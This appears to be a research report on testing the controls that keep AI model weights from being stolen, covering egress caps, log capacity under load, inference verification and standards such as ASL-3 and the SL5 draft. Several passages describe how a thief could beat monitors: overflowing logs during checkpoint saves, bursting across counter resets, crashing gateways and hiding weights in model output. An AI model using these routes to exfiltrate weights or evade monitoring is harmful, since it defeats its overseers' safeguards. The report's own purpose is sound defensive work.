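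Every pair of values from different categories occurs somewhere in the table. For instance, the AI agent tries all five routes, works in all four environments and handles all three kinds of data. The tests cover agents in notebooks, agents using cloud storage, and notebooks connected to cloud storage, but none has an agent sending data from a notebook to cloud storage. They would therefore miss a fault that occurs only when all three are combined. Covering every set of three values would take at least 80 tests.

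Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and don't consider it enough for critical software. The gap is probably worse for security, because their statistics describe failures that users and testers ran into, and an intruder can search for the rare combination that works.

If a script can run all 240 tests overnight, that is the better choice. Pairwise testing becomes more useful as categories are added. Adding ten destinations and two versions of the internet protocol raises the number of combinations to 4,800, while the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair rises only to 50. NIST's free ACTS software generates the test lists.

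Someone still has to decide the correct result of each test, which Kuhn and colleagues treat as the most obvious difficulty. The written policy may not say, for example, whether an administrator may copy source code from a build runner to a laptop, and the developer should settle that before the test runs. The expected result should not be taken from the current settings, because a wrong setting would then produce a pass.

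### What a random sample shows

Tests of combinations usually treat one machine as typical of its environment. A tester can estimate how many machines actually enforce a rule by checking a random sample.

If 1% of the machines fail the test, *n* randomly chosen machines all pass with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, where it is 4.95%. If more than 1% fail, a run without failures is even less likely. So 299 random checks without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of machines fail.

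The calculation is much the same for 10,000 machines as for a million, which makes sampling attractive to large operators. Stronger claims require more checks. For example, showing that fewer than 0.1% of machines fail takes 2,995 checks without a failure.

But a thief needs only one faulty machine, and in a group of 10,000, "fewer than 1%" could still mean 99 faulty machines. If exactly one machine is faulty, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the tester would have to check 9,500 machines, and checking all 10,000 would take little more work.

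Faults also come in groups. If 50 of the 10,000 machines came from an old template that lacks the rule, a random sample of 299 would miss all of them about 22% of the time. Testing one machine from each template would find the problem, provided that machines from the same template have stayed alike. It makes sense to do that test first, then use the random sample to look for machines that have drifted from their template.

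Neither method covers machines that are missing from the inventory. A sample drawn from a list can't include a forgotten cloud account or a server that a research team set up for a finished project. These machines are also more likely to lack the controls, since the software that installs the controls often works from the same list. The tester can estimate the gap by taking addresses from another source, such as a day's network traffic, and looking them up in the inventory. If 10 of 500 are missing, the list probably omits about 2% of the machines active that day. This check would miss machines that sent no traffic that day.

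Operators with automated tools can check the settings of every listed machine, so sampling is now most useful for tests that are too resource-intensive to run on all of them, such as real transfers of large files.

### Testing under load

Kuhn and colleagues mention a router that fails only when it handles a particular protocol above a certain packet rate. Testing it under light traffic would not reveal the failure. Configuration proofs would also miss it, because the settings don't change when the network gets busy.

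Logs are an obvious weak point. A logging system that can process 50,000 records a second and normally receives 20,000 might receive 80,000 a second for ten minutes while the cluster saves a checkpoint. The backlog would grow by 30,000 records a second and reach 18 million. A record that arrived at the end of the save would wait six minutes for processing, and so would any alert that depended on it. If the system could hold only five million waiting records, it would fill up in under three minutes and then lose three of every eight new records, so a thief who waited for a checkpoint save would have a fair chance of leaving no record.

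An engineer can test for this by attempting 1,000 forbidden transfers, each with a numbered dummy file, during a real checkpoint save and repeating the run at a quiet time. Missing numbers in the log show which records the system lost. The delay before each alert shows whether warnings still arrive in time, and any file that reaches the receiver shows the control failed open for at least part of the run. The engineer should add traffic in steps and watch the training jobs, because a load test can slow the work the controls are supposed to permit.

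Ordinary monitoring may not be able to keep up with an AI training cluster, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used security standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. Those standards assume that most of the important traffic crosses the edge of a data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, however, enormous volumes of traffic move between machines inside the data centre, and the fast networks that join AI processors have no points where anyone could inspect or block it.

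Where a network has no inspection point, testing has to concentrate on the places where data can leave it, such as checkpoint storage and the systems that manage the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where processor networks and management networks need substitute controls. Each substitute needs a new test, since the standard test would have no control to check.

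The review also points out that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intrusion. Staff may hesitate to isolate a machine if doing so stops a training run, so a test of the human response should include a case where the correct action means losing computing time.

The review analyses standards and doesn't measure monitoring systems, so it gives developers a good reason to run load tests, but they can't use it to predict the results. Official guidance is still in draft. In July 2026, NIST published its own threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for public comment.

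### Counting false alarms

A timely alert can still be useless if it arrives among a thousand false ones. Suppose a developer's systems make 10 million permitted transfers a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags 0.01% of them. That produces 1,000 false alarms a day. Investigating them at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten people. If the software also detects one real theft that day, only one alarm in 1,001 is genuine.

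If the software blocks what it flags, the same error rate means it refuses 1,000 legitimate transfers a day. Cutting the rate to 0.001% reduces that to 100, but the stricter threshold will probably miss more thefts.

A test therefore has to measure both missed thefts and false alarms. Testers can plant transfers to measure how many thefts the software detects, and run it on ordinary traffic for a period to measure how often it raises false alarms. If they used only planted transfers, software that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

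Configuration checks can also flag things that aren't real faults. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that when Access Analyzer can't determine whether a policy gives an outsider access, it reports that the policy does. This is sensible for a security tool, but someone has to review the extra findings. Brown and colleagues found that a complete analysis can hide the real faults among many technically correct but uninteresting violations, such as blocked packets with forged sender addresses.

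### How long a fault stays open

If a control is equally likely to break at any moment between two scheduled tests, the average wait until the next test is half the interval. The fault therefore lasts an average of about 15 days with monthly tests and 12 hours with daily tests, plus the time needed for repair.

This assumes that the test detects the fault on the first try. An intermittent fault, like the loss of one alert in ten described earlier, will take an average of ten tests to detect. If tests are weekly, that means an average wait of half a week for the first test and nine more weeks for the tenth. Running the test 30 times in each weekly session would reduce the chance of missing the fault in that session to about 4%.

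Many faults begin with a change to the system, so testing straight after each change shortens the exposure using far fewer resources than testing every hour. This works only if the testing software detects the change. AWS warns that Access Analyzer can take up to 30 minutes to update its findings on outside access after someone edits a policy. Editing a resource control policy, which limits access across a whole organisation, doesn't trigger a new analysis, so the findings may be out of date until the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later.

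An insider who knows the schedule can open a route just after one test and close it before the next. Running each daily test at a random time makes this riskier for the insider and raises the average exposure to an accidental fault only from 12 hours to 14. Even so, a route that is open for one hour would escape a single daily test 23 times out of 24. To detect such a route reliably, the developer has to log every rule change and compare the log with the approved changes.

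## Limits on outbound data, 2024 to early 2026: how they are sized and tested

The tests described so far check whether a forbidden route is closed, but some routes have to stay open. A server that answers customers sends data to the internet all day, and a thief who takes over that server can send model weights the same way. In 2024, RAND and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt each proposed egress limits, which cap the data leaving a system, as a defence. Model weights are so much larger than useful answers that a cap with room for the answers might still make stealing the weights take months.

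A cap on a connection has the same effect however the thief got in. RAND (2024) identified 38 kinds of attack on model weights and estimated that the most capable states had a better than 80% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software. A developer can't expect to find every such flaw first, but it can check that a network connection is slow. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, though Greenblatt thought that forcing thieves to try this would be a big win.

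### What RAND and Greenblatt proposed

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and gave example caps for the top three of its five security levels. The table shows how long a thief using the whole cap would need to transfer a 1 TB model out. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the space they occupy, because models still work fairly well at lower numerical precision and part of a model might be dangerous by itself.

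| Level and intended opponent | Example cap | Time for 1 TB to leave | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: criminal groups and insiders | 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code on the weights | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: most operations by leading state hackers | 5% a year over all network connections together, enforced in hardware | 20 years | 2 years |
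| SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, by any means | 20 months | 2 months |

For SL3, RAND describes a server with one connection for incoming code and another that returns at most 400 KB of results an hour. That is nearly 900 bits a second, about nine times RAND's estimate of human reading speed (about 100 bits a second). RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with no more than about 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 GB would leave in a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. A developer that adopted the quotas would still need a separate limit on the total.

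The SL5 cap gives the shortest times because it is a fixed amount, and RAND expected models to grow well beyond 1 TB. Several people must also approve anything that leaves the isolated network. Even so, a developer with a 1 TB model should probably choose a smaller cap.

The SL4 cap would be far too tight for a public service. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, which is 7,300 times what the cap would allow for a 1 TB model. If ten data centres shared the work equally, each would still produce 730 times its allowance. Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

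In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in February 2024, Greenblatt considered whether an upload cap could accommodate public traffic. That depends on how many tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) a model produces over its working life. Greenblatt reasoned that a developer whose best model was producing vastly more text than it had learned from would do better to spend more on training, so the model's total output should be at most a few powers of ten larger than its weights.

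Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would fill 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In an experiment for the proposal, Fabien Roger compressed the answers of small models to less than one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

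Greenblatt's design keeps the weights in an inner data centre, which sends compressed answers to an outer one that serves customers. Customers' prompts travel inwards, so they don't count towards the cap, and the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can stay inside. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply prevent all but physical theft, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful defence. Greenblatt disclaimed security expertise and the estimates were guesses, but others took up the idea. Anthropic had deployed egress limits by May 2025, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for caps in hardware.

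### How long a theft would take

A simple formula gives the time a theft would take:

T = S / (k × u × R)

Here S is the size of the weights, k is how many times smaller the thief can make them, R is the cap, and u is the share of the cap the thief can use undetected.

If a data centre caps outbound data at 100 GB a day and a thief can use 10% of that, the thief gets 10 GB out each day and needs 100 days to steal a 1 TB model. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft takes 25 days. If the data centre also has eight gateways and the engineers applied the cap to each one separately, the real cap is 800 GB a day, and stealing the compressed weights takes about three days.

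The cap works only if T is longer than the time the developer needs to detect and stop the theft. A thief who doesn't try to hide could use all the traffic from the eight gateways and finish the same theft in seven and a half hours, so an alert that waits until Monday morning would be too late. The developer therefore has to compare the fast theft with its response time, and the slow theft with the time its deeper investigations take to find a hidden intruder.

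A developer can also use the formula to set the cap. For 30 days' protection of a 1 TB model, assuming k = 10 and u = 10%, the cap is about 33 GB a day.

Engineers can measure S and R directly, but u depends on how well the monitoring works. To estimate it, testers can mix dummy weights into outgoing traffic, starting at 1% of the cap and increasing the share until someone notices. A more skilled thief might get a larger share out unnoticed, so the result is a minimum for u, and the T calculated from it is a maximum. A developer can't measure k, because it depends on techniques that thieves may have and the developer may not. Brown, Rivera and colleagues concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression makes stealing weights over a network more practical, which is a good reason to assume a large k.

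### Testing the cap

An engineer measures the real cap by sending random data to an outside receiver until the gateway stops it. The data should be random because a gateway that compresses traffic would shrink a file of zeros to almost nothing. The receiver's count should match the gateway's. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable so that several independent meters could read it, which would give the engineer more counts to compare. The meters should count everything on the cable, including each packet's addressing information, since a thief could hide data there too.

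Testing a gateway with its cap lowered to 1 GB can miss faults that appear only at higher volumes. Some counters return to zero after about 4.3 GB, the most bytes that a 32-bit number can record. A gateway with such a counter would pass the test at 1 GB but never enforce a cap of 100 GB. The developer should therefore run a full-size test before a gateway enters service and after any change to how it counts. Because a full-size test uses up the day's allowance and interrupts service to customers, the developer can use smaller tests in between.

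A cap of 100 GB a day may also let a thief send out 200 GB in less than three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the count resets at midnight, the thief can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Other gateways let unused allowance build up so that a busy hour doesn't interrupt service. To find the largest possible burst, the engineer leaves the gateway idle until its allowance is full, then sends data at top speed through the moment of the reset.

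Eight gateways that each pass a test of a 100 GB daily limit can still let out 800 GB a day between them, so the engineer has to send data through all of them at once and add up what arrives. Giving each gateway an eighth of the total limit would solve the problem, but a busy gateway would then block customers' transfers while others had unused allowance. A shared count avoids this as long as the gateways can communicate. The engineer should therefore also cut the link between them and check that each gateway falls back to its own eighth.

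Restarting a gateway may erase its count of the data already sent. An engineer can check this by using 60% of the allowance, restarting the gateway and trying to send another 60%. The gateway should stop the second transfer when it reaches 40% of the allowance. If it doesn't, a thief who can crash the gateway ten times a day can send about 1 TB a day. The engineer should also attempt a transfer during the restart, in case the gateway passes traffic before it loads the limit.

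None of these tests covers routes that bypass the gateways. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including build machines, training jobs that save files where anyone can read them, and backups. Backups are particularly awkward because a thief who copies an encrypted backup from another site only needs to get the key out of the main data centre, and a key is small enough to fit under any cap. The developer therefore has to test the limits at every site that holds a copy of the weights, even an encrypted copy.

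For SL4, RAND recommends "blue-dye testing", in which software inside the protected environment continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. RAND also recommends that a team start from the server that stores the weights and look for creative ways out.

The engineer also needs to test whether the cap would block permitted traffic to customers, and can do so by replaying the outgoing traffic from the service's busiest day. A cap that is high enough for an ordinary day may be too low when a new product launches, and staff under pressure to restore service might then raise it and forget to lower it again.

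### Checking that outgoing text is genuine

Even under a perfect cap, a thief could use steganography to hide weights inside ordinary-looking answers, for example by choosing between synonyms. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed flagging outgoing text that a language model rates as improbable. Such a filter would detect pages of numbers, but a careful thief could still hide data in natural sentences.

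Rinberg and colleagues therefore check whether the developer's model would have produced the exact outbound text. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible token and uses a random number to choose one. A second machine with the same model, prompt and random numbers should choose almost all the same tokens. The differences arise mainly because processors add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding.

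In their design, a gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the random seed. A separate verification server then checks a random selection of the answers. It can calculate the probabilities for a whole finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer. For each token, the server estimates how likely benign rounding differences were to lead to that choice. If this is unlikely, the server labels the token "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top choices and "dangerous" otherwise.

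The researchers calculated the most data that any method could hide, rather than trying to imagine every method. If the checker would accept only one token at some point in the answer, the thief can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the thief can hide one bit by choosing between them, and if it would accept eight, three bits. Adding up the bits at every point gives a limit for the whole answer.

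The test used 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens from four open models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry hidden data past the checker. In the formula, this reduces u to 0.005, so stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take 200 days instead of one. This assumes the thief can't shrink the weights. Shrinking them tenfold (k = 10) would cut the time to 20 days.

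The paper gives two false-alarm rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. At four bytes a token, 1 TB of text a day is about 250 billion tokens. If the server checked 1% of them, it would wrongly flag 250,000 tokens a day at the lower rate and 25 million at the higher one. Nobody could review these individually, so a developer would have to combine the scores by customer, machine or period. Rinberg and colleagues don't choose a grouping, because the best one depends on how the thief spreads the data.

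A developer with close control of its machines leaves thieves less room to hide stolen data in a model's answers, because the answers vary less. When the researchers sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of points. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, they branched at 0.2% of points.

The limit holds only under certain assumptions, and a developer would have to test each one. The log must contain every answer exactly as it left, so testers should try to send one answer that skips the log and another that differs from its logged version. They should also try to predict which answers the server will check, and to choose the random numbers themselves. Then they can alter some answers and see whether anyone responds. A single altered answer may not stand out from the false alarms, so the server needs to check enough answers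 to find many altered ones. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, the server has to check 12,460 at random for a 99% chance of including at least 100 that contain it.

The study measured only ordinary prompts, but a thief could look for prompts that give the model more close choices. It also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check. Both gaps matter for commercial services, though neither seems impossible to close. Anthropic has since built a prototype of such a verifier.

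### Compressing legitimate traffic

A developer can also lower R by making legitimate answers smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to do this. All three rely on a smaller model, kept outside the protected environment, whose loss the developer can accept.

The safest method reproduces the original text exactly. The small model predicts each token, and the sender uses few bits for tokens the model rated as likely and more for unlikely ones. The researchers trained add-ons to the small model for ten topics, such as code and fiction. On real chats, these reduced the compressed size from 18% of the original text to 9%. When software chose the add-on from the prompt alone, the compressed size was 10%, even though the software chose the right topic only 55% of the time.

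Asking the large model to rewrite its answer concisely before it was compressed reduced the size to 3–4% on competition mathematics and programming problems. The customer then gets the rewritten answer instead of the original. The researchers found little loss of accuracy from choosing the most compressible answers, but they didn't measure whether the explanations stayed clear.

In the most extreme method, a small model attempts a problem and then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A large model answers them, and the small one revises its work. The large model's side can run its own copy of the small model to reproduce the questions, so only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku solved 23%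 to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones after revising its work.

Opus's answers contributed less than these figures suggest. Haiku recovered 19% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them, and it did slightly better alone on algebra. Opus also had the correct solutions to refer to, which it wouldn't have in a working service. Recovery on programming problems rose more, from 38% to 52%, when Opus asked the questions as well, but in practice the small model would have to come up with them itself. Rinberg says the question method isn't ready for production.

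Exact compression is closer to practical use. If it reduced 1 TB of daily text to 100 GB, the developer could cap outbound data at 100 GB a day. A thief using the whole cap would then need ten days to take a 1 TB model, or one day if k = 10. But the sending and receiving computers must calculate identical probabilities, and one rounding difference can make the rest of an answer unreadable. A developer should therefore test compression across the different processors it uses. It should also test the languages and kinds of data its customers request, because text that compresses badly would use up the cap sooner.

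### Objections and replies

One objection to upload limits is that legitimate traffic is too large. A comment on Rinberg's post estimates that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that leading models are also 1 to 10 TB. If those two sizes are equal, six months of answers would be about 180 times as large as the weights, or 18 times if the answers were compressed tenfold. Greenblatt's hope that a model's lifetime output might be smaller than its weights therefore looks wrong for a popular public service. Reasoning models help somewhat, because much of their work never leaves the data centre. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests that OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably used more computing power for each token sent to users than the original GPT-4 did.

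Rinberg replies that a cap gives monitoring more time to detect a theft. A thief could take the whole model in a day only by replacing nearly all the answers, and customers would notice. This is a reasonable defence of loose caps on public servers if the developer has tested how quickly it would respond. Caps can be much more effective in a research cluster, where little outbound data is legitimate.

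Outbound data is harder to cap when training spans several data centres, because the sites may exchange more data than the weights contain. Greenblatt suggested training at a separate site with even stricter limits, then physically carrying the finished weights to the site that serves customers. If one site is too small, the developer could treat several as a single protected zone and cap only the traffic that leaves it. The links between sites would then have no useful cap, so testers would need to confirm that these links connect only sites within the zone and that all the sites are equally secure.

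Small models are the hardest to protect with outbound caps. RAND warned that caps might stop being workable if much smaller models became dangerous. Some valuable files are already tiny. Rinberg considers a team that runs a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 MB. The team's normal traffic is about 0.7 GB a day, so under a cap of that size a thief could take the add-on in between 20 minutes and 8 hours. Compressing the team's traffic would make the theft take longer, but not by enough to rely on. For files this small, the developer has to depend on controlling who can read them and which programs can run beside them.

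## Deployments and standards, 2025 and 2026: what was promised and what must be tested

In May 2024, RAND named seven measures that AI developers should adopt first. They included keeping every copy of a model's weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and paying outsiders to attack the defences. None was widely used, but RAND thought developers could adopt all of them within a year. A year later Anthropic announced that it had adopted several, but published far more about the controls than about how well they performed in tests.

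### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) when it released the model Claude Opus 4. The company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so as a precaution it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, before deciding whether the model needed them. The security half of ASL-3 commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

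Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet this standard. They included egress limits, two-person approval for access to weights, restrictions on which programs could run on staff laptops, and extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also set up decoy systems that honest employees have no reason to touch, so any contact with one is suspicious. About 5% of its employees worked on security.

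The company called its egress limits "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough in May 2025. The limits had already been useful in another way, because engineers have to find out how data leaves before they can cap it, and testers need the same information.

Anthropic describes several kinds of testing. Its staff ran red-team exercises to look for overlooked weaknesses while deciding which attacks to defend against. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Penetration testers simulated attacks, and a bug bounty programme paid outsiders who found flaws. The company also held several security certifications that required audits, and promised further risk assessments, with the frequency depending on how fast the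 threats changed.

This is good evidence that skilled people were looking for faults. But the account of the security measures gives no results from these exercises and no fixed interval between tests. A reader can't tell what share of machines the tests covered, whether two-person approval ever failed, or how long staff took to respond to an alert.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about the software that stops Claude from helping with weapons. It disclosed that testers had found a few potentially effective ways around that software, that the company had found fixes, and that the software sometimes blocked legitimate requests. There is a reasonable case for saying less about network security, because describing an open route helps thieves until someone closes it. But some figures would help them very little, such as the share of clusters tested in the past week or the typical time between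 a test alert and a human response.

Anthropic's list of unfinished work is probably the most informative part for a tester. Besides reducing exceptions, the company wanted to fix risks sooner after they appear, automate more of its compliance monitoring, and bring in outside experts more often. These are the right things to work on, and they suggest that much of the checking was still manual and occasional in May 2025.

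### The dispute over cloud partners

In late 2025, when Microsoft was about to join Amazon and Google in offering Claude from its own data centres, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably violating its ASL-3 commitment. The attackers Anthropic had promised to resist include corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google run the buildings where Claude's weights are in use, so if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could walk up to the machines, alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine it controlled. Few computers can protect the contents of their memory from a competent team with unlimited physical access. The critic concluded that Anthropic was not highly protected against such a team.

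The critic saw about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, but complained that a written commitment should mean what it appears to mean.

An Anthropic employee replied that the scenario was outside the standard, which excludes "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The employee took this to mean that someone at a cloud company could be such an insider. The critic answered that nearly everyone takes "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic, and the standard's list of attackers does refer to "internal employees".

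The employee then narrowed the claim, saying that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves, so Anthropic had still promised to resist a partner's technician who could reach the machine but lacked that authorisation. The employee believed that the company was well protected against such people, but didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. A second employee, from the security team, wrote that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment without exception and that it couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

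Part of this disagreement is about whether the word "insiders" includes a cloud company's technicians and executives. No security test could settle that question, and Anthropic could have answered it by defining the term. The critic's reading was the more natural one as the text stood.

The remaining question is whether a partner's staff could get the weights out, which is a question of fact. Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration testing. This requirement shows what the partners agreed to do, but the results of the penetration tests would have been better evidence. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to an outside review of Amazon's servers, which found no sign that an Amazon employee could access customers' data on them. The review is relevant to one of the three companies, but the critic's scenario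 involved people who could tamper with the hardware.

The chips may offer little protection in that case. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. This supports the critic's view that physical access is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a theft would succeed against a particular company's racks, guards and cameras.

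A direct test would have put dummy weights on an ordinary Claude server in a partner's data centre. The testers would have had a technician's badge and help from a manager who could edit the access log and reassign machines, but no permission to read the weights. They would have had a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to recover a readable part of the dummy weights. Anthropic's monitoring staff would not have known about the test, so it would have shown whether the company could notice a theft that its partner was hiding.

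The critic would have been right about that partner if the testers had succeeded. If they had failed, Anthropic would have had decent evidence that one company's hardware and procedures worked, and would have needed to repeat the test at the other two. An independent auditor could have published the result without revealing the method. The cloud companies might well have refused, because such a test brings people with tools into buildings that hold other customers' data. Using a spare rack in a separate room would reduce that risk, but the test would then leave out some of the building's real guards and routines.

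### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working on protection that might stop the most capable governments, which ASL-3 was never meant to do. It wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard with advice from security staff at AI developers, among others. The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

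The isolated network may link several sites, but each weight enclave inside it has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Because the enclaves run only tested and signed code, researchers can't type code into a machine inside an enclave and run it.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the data going out. Thiergart and colleagues intend this cap to hold even if an intruder has defeated every other defence undetected. To stay within the cap, they suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and using software to combine the results of many experiments before sending them. A powerful model in the enclave could also send out only a short research plan for less capable models elsewhere to carry out.

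The cap may be a very heavy burden for developers who train one model across several sites, because any exchange above it has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft's one speculative solution is for couriers to carry the updates between sites once a day. It lists the whole problem as an open question.

The draft keeps NIST's requirement for exfiltration tests but leaves the interval between tests blank. It is more specific about other tests. Guards must respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, a developer must test a sample to check that the host computer can't read the chip's memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

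Leaving the interval blank makes some sense, because one interval would not suit every part of the design. A sealed hardware limiter should behave the same way next month, while the software that decides which programs may run in the enclave will change with every new experiment. But a developer could easily fill in the blank with a single number that suits the limiter and is far too long for the software. It would be better to set an interval for each mechanism and list the events that require an immediate test, such as replacing a network device or changing who can sign code.

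A fault in a duplicate protection is easy to miss. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites. If one stops encrypting, the other still protects the traffic, so a tester who looks only at the traffic leaving the building would record a pass and miss the fault. To find it, the tester has to also inspect the traffic between the two devices, and then test the outer device by itself with harmless data.

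### RAND's SL3 controls

Most developers will need less drastic measures sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND chose them to address 31 kinds of attack feasible for such attackers, and expects that a developer could phase them in over six to 12 months. In 2024 RAND had asked readers to treat its security levels as guidelines, not requirements. The new report turns one level into a standardised list that a developer, customer or regulator could check against.

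| Standard | Main attackers | Contents | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | Criminals, corporate spies and insiders with little access | More than 100 new controls | In use from May 2025 |
| RAND's SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | 262 controls | Six to 12 months to introduce |
| SL5 draft | The most capable governments | Isolated networks, weight enclaves and hardware caps | Ready for use by 2028 or 2029 |

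RAND and the SL5 Task Force both built on NIST's catalogue of controls, which makes testing easier to organise because NIST also publishes methods for assessing those controls. A 2025 NIST draft explains how to develop automated tests for the controls that software can check. The tests compare a system's actual state with a specified desired state. This works well for continuously monitoring drift, but it can't replace an attempted transfer.

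A developer could test the 262 controls in RAND's report one at a time, or imitate the report's 31 attacks from start to finish. If each control took half a day to test by hand, testing all of them once a month would occupy more than six people full-time. Imitating the 31 attacks seems like less work and is closer to what a thief would do.

When a defence stops a simulated attack early, the later defences go untested. Suppose a tester imitates a thief who steals an employee's password, logs in to the cluster, finds the weights and sends them out. If the login page requires a physical key, the attack ends before it reaches the storage permissions or the egress limit. The tester should record that result, then continue from inside the cluster as though the thief had got past the login. Restarting the attack after each barrier tests all of them and shows how many would have to fail before the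 weights got out. If one failure would be enough, the developer has a problem even if every test passed.

Some controls, such as reviews of old accounts, never appear in a simulated attack because their purpose is to keep other controls working. They need separate checks, which software can often do by comparing two lists.

### Checks that fall out of date

Governments have also begun to regulate the most capable models, and many of their rules rely on assessments at particular moments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined European and American rules as of January 2026. They argue that such assessments suit a product released in numbered versions better than a system that a company uses internally and keeps changing. For example, staff might assess a model in January, then train it daily on company data and give it new tools throughout February.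 By March it could be substantially more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to require a new assessment.

Kwon and Casper write about assessing models, but the same thing can happen to access controls. Suppose an agent can read a company's code in January. In February an engineer lets it run commands, and in March another lets it start jobs on the cluster. Each permission may be sensible, but together they might let the agent start a job under an account that can read the weights, which a containment test from January would not have covered.

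The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, approved in July 2025, deals with change better than most of the rules Kwon and Casper examined. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. As Kwon and Casper describe it, changes in the computing power behind a model or in what the model can access call for lighter evaluations between the full ones. Access to additional tools can also require an update to the company's formal report on the model. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved.

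These triggers could be very useful for testing containment, since a new tool often gives a model a new way out of the sandbox. A developer that already has to notice when a model gets a new tool could run the network tests then, with little extra effort.

However, the company decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier assessment. It also defines its own levels of acceptable risk, so it could class internal use as low-risk and apply few safeguards there. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. They would learn that the company has a process for testing its security but would not see the results.

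California and New York require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws don't require the underlying data. A developer could truthfully write that all its tests had passed after testing one cluster out of ten. Adding the test coverage, the date of each test and the number of open exceptions would take little space and make the summary much harder to misread.

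Annual checks are still useful for walls, contracts and reporting lines, which change slowly. But firewall rules and agents' permissions change often, so the part of a certificate that covers them will soon be out of date.

### Auditing the tests

Somebody also has to check the testers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that AI developers adopt internal audit, which is common in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors examine how a company manages its risks and report to its board, so the managers they criticise can't easily suppress the findings. The EU Code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

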